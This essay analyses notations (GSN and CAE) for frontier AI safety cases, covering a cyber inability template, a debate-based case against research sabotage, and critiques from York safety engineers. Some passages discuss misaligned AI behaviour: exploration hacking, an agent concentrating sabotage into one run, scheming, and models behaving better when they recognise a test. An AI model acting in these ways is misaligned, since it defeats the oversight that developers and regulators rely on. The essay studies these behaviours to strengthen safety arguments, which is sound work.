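|---|---|---|
| Claim C3.1 | The system cannot raise a Technical Non-Expert to the next level of skill at attacking infrastructure | Goal |
| Argument A3 | Tests on proxy tasks stand in for the attack | Strategy |
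| Claims C4.1 and C4.2 | The system stays below the thresholds for finding weaknesses and for exploiting them | Two goals |
| Side-claim C4.x | The tasks and thresholds are adequate | A goal, an assumption, or a confidence argument |
| Side-claim C5.x | Nothing else about the tasks matters | Assumption |
| Defeaters D5.1 and D5.2 | Evaluators may pick tasks that the system does badly on, and combined scores may miss real-world ability | Goals with Challenges links, from the dialectic extension |
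| Definitions in an appendix | What "Technical Non-Expert" and "Uplift" mean | Context nodes |

C4.x is the difficult element. If the author makes it a goal, it keeps its evidence but looks like a third test result. If the author makes it an assumption, it no longer needs evidence, although the template supports it with experiments and expert opinion. If the author puts it in a confidence argument behind an Assurance Claim Point, the main diagram has only the two test results under the goal, and a hurried reader may think they are enough to establish it. The author could also omit C4.x and still follow GSN's core rules.

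GSN would make the definitions more visible by putting them in context nodes beside the goals, whereas readers of the template have to look them up. The template defines "uplift" as raising an attacker to the level of a more skilled type of attacker. The type above the Technical Non-Expert is a "Cybersecurity Apprentice", with one to three years of professional experience. A data analyst who becomes much better at hacking, but not quite as good as an apprentice, therefore counts as having received no uplift.

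Redrawing the step also exposes an ambiguity. Goemans and colleagues call the tasks adequate if the system's failure "in either task suite" means that the risk model is of no concern. This could mean that failing one suite is enough, since an attacker has to both find a weakness and exploit it. But then a model that was very good at finding weaknesses would pass if it could not exploit them, even though its user might get help with exploiting them elsewhere. In GSN, the links would mean only that the two results together are enough, which is the more cautious reading.

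### Confidence in the template's claims

The template treats every claim as either true or false. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have varying confidence in the claims, and suggest research on assigning probabilities to them. They chose not to put a number on acceptable risk because they thought doing so would suggest more rigour than anyone could deliver.

Three months later, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* took up the question of how likely a safety claim is to be true. An official deciding whether to approve a system needs to know this when the developer claims that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to check the argument's logic and then estimate that probability. This is supposed to help the developer see which doubts matter most and when it has done enough work, but the researchers found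 such numbers hard to produce.

The template puts five side-claims (C2.x, C3.x, C4.x, C6.x and C7.x) between the claim about cyber risk and any one test result. If assessors were 95 per cent sure of each, and the five were independent, the chance that all of them held would be about 77 per cent, even if nobody doubted any of the test scores. More testing of the same kind would not raise that figure. A developer who wanted more confidence would have to work on the side-claims, for example by checking whether the proxy tasks predict real hacking ability.

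An author can do this without CAE. Clymer and colleagues propose turning a GSN diagram into a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, and mention that NASA has evaluated some spacecraft safety cases this way. But Assurance 2.0 gives rules for each kind of step, and a template that already has side-claims is easier to fit to those rules.

### A safety case built on theory

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI agent that could cause serious harm but would not. The agent does research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people are. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by inventing results that the company cannot check.

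The proposed safeguard is training by debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, a judge that simulates human judgement decides between them, and training rewards them accordingly. In the version that Buhl and colleagues have in mind, one system breaks its conclusion into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They argue for four key claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
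2. An agent that plays that well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small after deployment, because training continues.
4. That many mistakes cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The evidence for these claims would be mostly proofs and other theory, and much of it does not exist. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence box blank in two places. One is under the claim that the main way training could go wrong is "exploration hacking", in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. They call this claim mostly a hunch. A GSN author could show the same gap with a hollow diamond.

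The sketch uses three of the five CAE blocks: decomposition, substitution and evidence incorporation. In keeping with the idea behind the blocks, its appendix requires a side-claim for every substitution, and for every decomposition unless the subclaims logically imply the claim. But Buhl and colleagues also leave out the side-claim in some steps that are not strictly deductive, if rewording the subclaims could make them so. A reader who finds no side-claim therefore cannot tell whether the step is deductive or Buhl and colleagues only expect that rewording could make it so.

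This matters for the fourth key claim, which depends partly on calculating how many bad actions to expect. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run, 0.1 per cent of them are bad, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. The average is two bad actions per run, and if they occur independently, the chance of ten or more is about 1 in 20,000. But an agent that wanted to sabotage a project could behave perfectly for many runs and then misbehave ten times in one, without changing its average much. The calculation therefore needs a side-claim that bad actions do not cluster. Buhl and colleagues describe this step of the argument as straightforward, though they do consider coordination between runs and propose resetting the data centre after each one.

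### The safety engineers' criticism

Feakins and colleagues think that frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In established industries, engineers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers mostly use safety cases to assess whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and not merely because the aircraft did not crash in tests.

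They also argue that AI researchers are inconsistent if they justify safety cases by their success in nuclear power and aviation but leave out the methods those industries use. Without those methods, that success is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI. This is a good point against anybody who relies on the record alone, but it doesn't count against the arguments in a safety case, which a reader can judge step by step.

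The comparison with aircraft is less convincing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* explains that developers do not build AI models to a full specification of their behaviour, and discover much of what a model can do only after training it. A safety case for an AI model therefore has to rely more on tests than one for a jet engine does. Developers can still make safer choices earlier, such as removing information about dangerous weapons from the training data, and Feakins and colleagues are right that a safety case should record those choices.

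The criticism also applies more to some of the AI work than to the rest. The cyber template covers only the decision to deploy, although it includes monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. The debate sketch is mostly about training but also covers deployment, so it is much closer to what the York researchers want.

Feakins and colleagues also object that the cyber template rests its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. They say this misses a core aspect of safety case notation. Their criticism holds for the CAE blocks, which call for an evidence incorporation step here. But basic CAE allows an author to leave that step out, and GSN has no place for it. The lowest goals in their own GSN example also rest directly on evidence.

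The more serious problem with that part of the template is that its evidence cannot support a claim that there is no risk of a novel attack. The evidence consists of monitoring for new attacks, the revision procedure and the emergency plan, which could support a claim that the developer would notice a novel attack and respond in time. Either notation could show this if the author added an intermediate claim above the evidence that stated exactly what the evidence establishes.

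The example by Feakins and colleagues is an argument that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It covers two hazardous events: the system helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the system pretending to share its developers' aims. For each event, it lists the controls applied during development, during deployment and after deployment. This division improves on the cyber template because a reviewer can immediately see if nothing was done during development. But Feakins and colleagues say that these are only two of many possible events, so the two branches cannot support the top goal on their own. The example is a demonstration, and a real case would also need to cover the other events and give a reason to think the list is complete.

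Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators read a "risk case" by outside experts alongside the developer's safety case, as if the system were on trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that they were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This shows that Clymer and colleagues changed the original idea, but not that their version would fail. A second document by people trying to find faults is a reasonable way to counter a developer's bias towards its own system.

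Despite their criticisms, the York researchers call the AI work "immensely influential" and want to combine it with established methods. They suggest building on frameworks including *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, a 2025 paper by Habli and six colleagues, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, which uses Assurance 2.0. They evidently do not regard the choice of notation as the main problem.

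### What AI companies publish

According to Buhl and colleagues, Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to producing similar documents. A developer could keep a commitment to write a safety case with a diagram, a table or ordinary prose. When outside reviewers checked DeepMind's published safety case about scheming against CAE, much of what they found missing was the reasoning that connects the boxes, including side-warrants.

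Companies also make safety arguments in documents that they do not call safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, arguably already contain inability arguments. AISI says that whenever it uses capability tests to show that a system is safe, it relies on an unwritten inability argument. It says that writing the argument down lets people find exactly where they disagree and see how the argument might fail for future systems.

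For example, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that a training method had cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues treat this as an implicit argument that the method reduces risk. In the terms of the CAE blocks, the percentages belong to a claim about behaviour measured in a set of tests, while the useful claim is that the model will rarely scheme when customers use it. Linking the two requires a side-claim that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave better because it recognises a test. A research paper can discuss this side-claim at length, but if it does not, there is no empty box to show the reader that the side-claim is missing.

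Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher whose criticism Feakins and colleagues discuss, wants companies to publish risk reports instead of safety cases, because he thinks that arguing for safety has bad effects on people's reasoning. A report that sets out the evidence without defending a conclusion doesn't need a top claim, so neither notation has an obvious place in it. An author could still use one for parts of the report, for example to explain why a test score suggests a certain level of risk.

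### Why so many of these authors chose CAE

Simplicity is the only reason anybody gives for preferring CAE to GSN. Basic CAE is simpler, but Goemans and colleagues did not use the basic version. Their diagrams contain claims, arguments, evidence, side-claims, defeaters and out-of-scope claims, which is six kinds of element, the same number as in core GSN. Their readers may still have found the diagrams easier to follow, since "claim" and "evidence" are ordinary words and GSN's "solution" is a confusing name for a test report.

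The audience matters at least as much as the notation. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), a robotics paper, stores its cases in SACM but draws them in GSN because practitioners generally know GSN better. This choice was also meant to help readers, but those readers were engineers who had seen safety cases before.

Precedent is also a documented reason for the choice of notation, at least for the later work. Buhl and colleagues state that they follow the cyber template, and three of the paper's four authors had worked on that template. The earlier control sketch that they cite also used CAE. Joshua Clymer co-wrote that sketch less than a year after recommending GSN. The most likely explanation is that he adopted the notation his new co-authors were already using, but he could also have changed his mind about GSN.

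Personal and institutional ties probably had some effect on the choice of notation. Goemans and colleagues thank Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the CAE blocks, for feedback, and say that the safety case templates he and his colleagues wrote for autonomous vehicles influenced how they structured their own. They do not say that this is why they chose CAE. Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at York, where GSN began, but the reason they give for using it is that industry uses it widely. They cite a 2014 figure, from York's own account of the impact of its research, that three-quarters of British military aircraft had GSN-based safety cases. Such ties do not explain every choice, since Clymer and colleagues used GSN in work that Feakins and colleagues list as independent.

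CAE may suit frontier AI because the reasoning is more doubtful than the evidence. Developers can run thousands of tests, and people mostly argue about what the results show. CAE blocks put that question in a separate box, the side-claim. This explanation is entirely an inference, because none of these authors gives it as a reason for rejecting GSN.

Clymer and colleagues, who use GSN, list six claims that an inability argument normally needs. Only one of them reports a test result, that the system could not do the proxy tasks even after training on them. The others include claims that a system that fails the tasks could not carry out the dangerous plans, that the training would have revealed the ability if the system had it, and that the testers were about as good as real attackers at thinking of plans. These three are ordinary claims in the GSN paper, but they are close to C4.x, C7.x and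 C3.x in the cyber template, where they appear as side-claims.

The gaps are likely to get wider. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that inability and control arguments will eventually fail, because both depend on the system's abilities staying below some limit. Developers would then have to argue that a system able to cause harm will not do so. A test can show directly that a model failed a task, but good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour later, especially if the model can tell when it is being tested. An author using either notation would need to state why the tests predict the model's later behaviour, and GSN would not prompt the author to do so.
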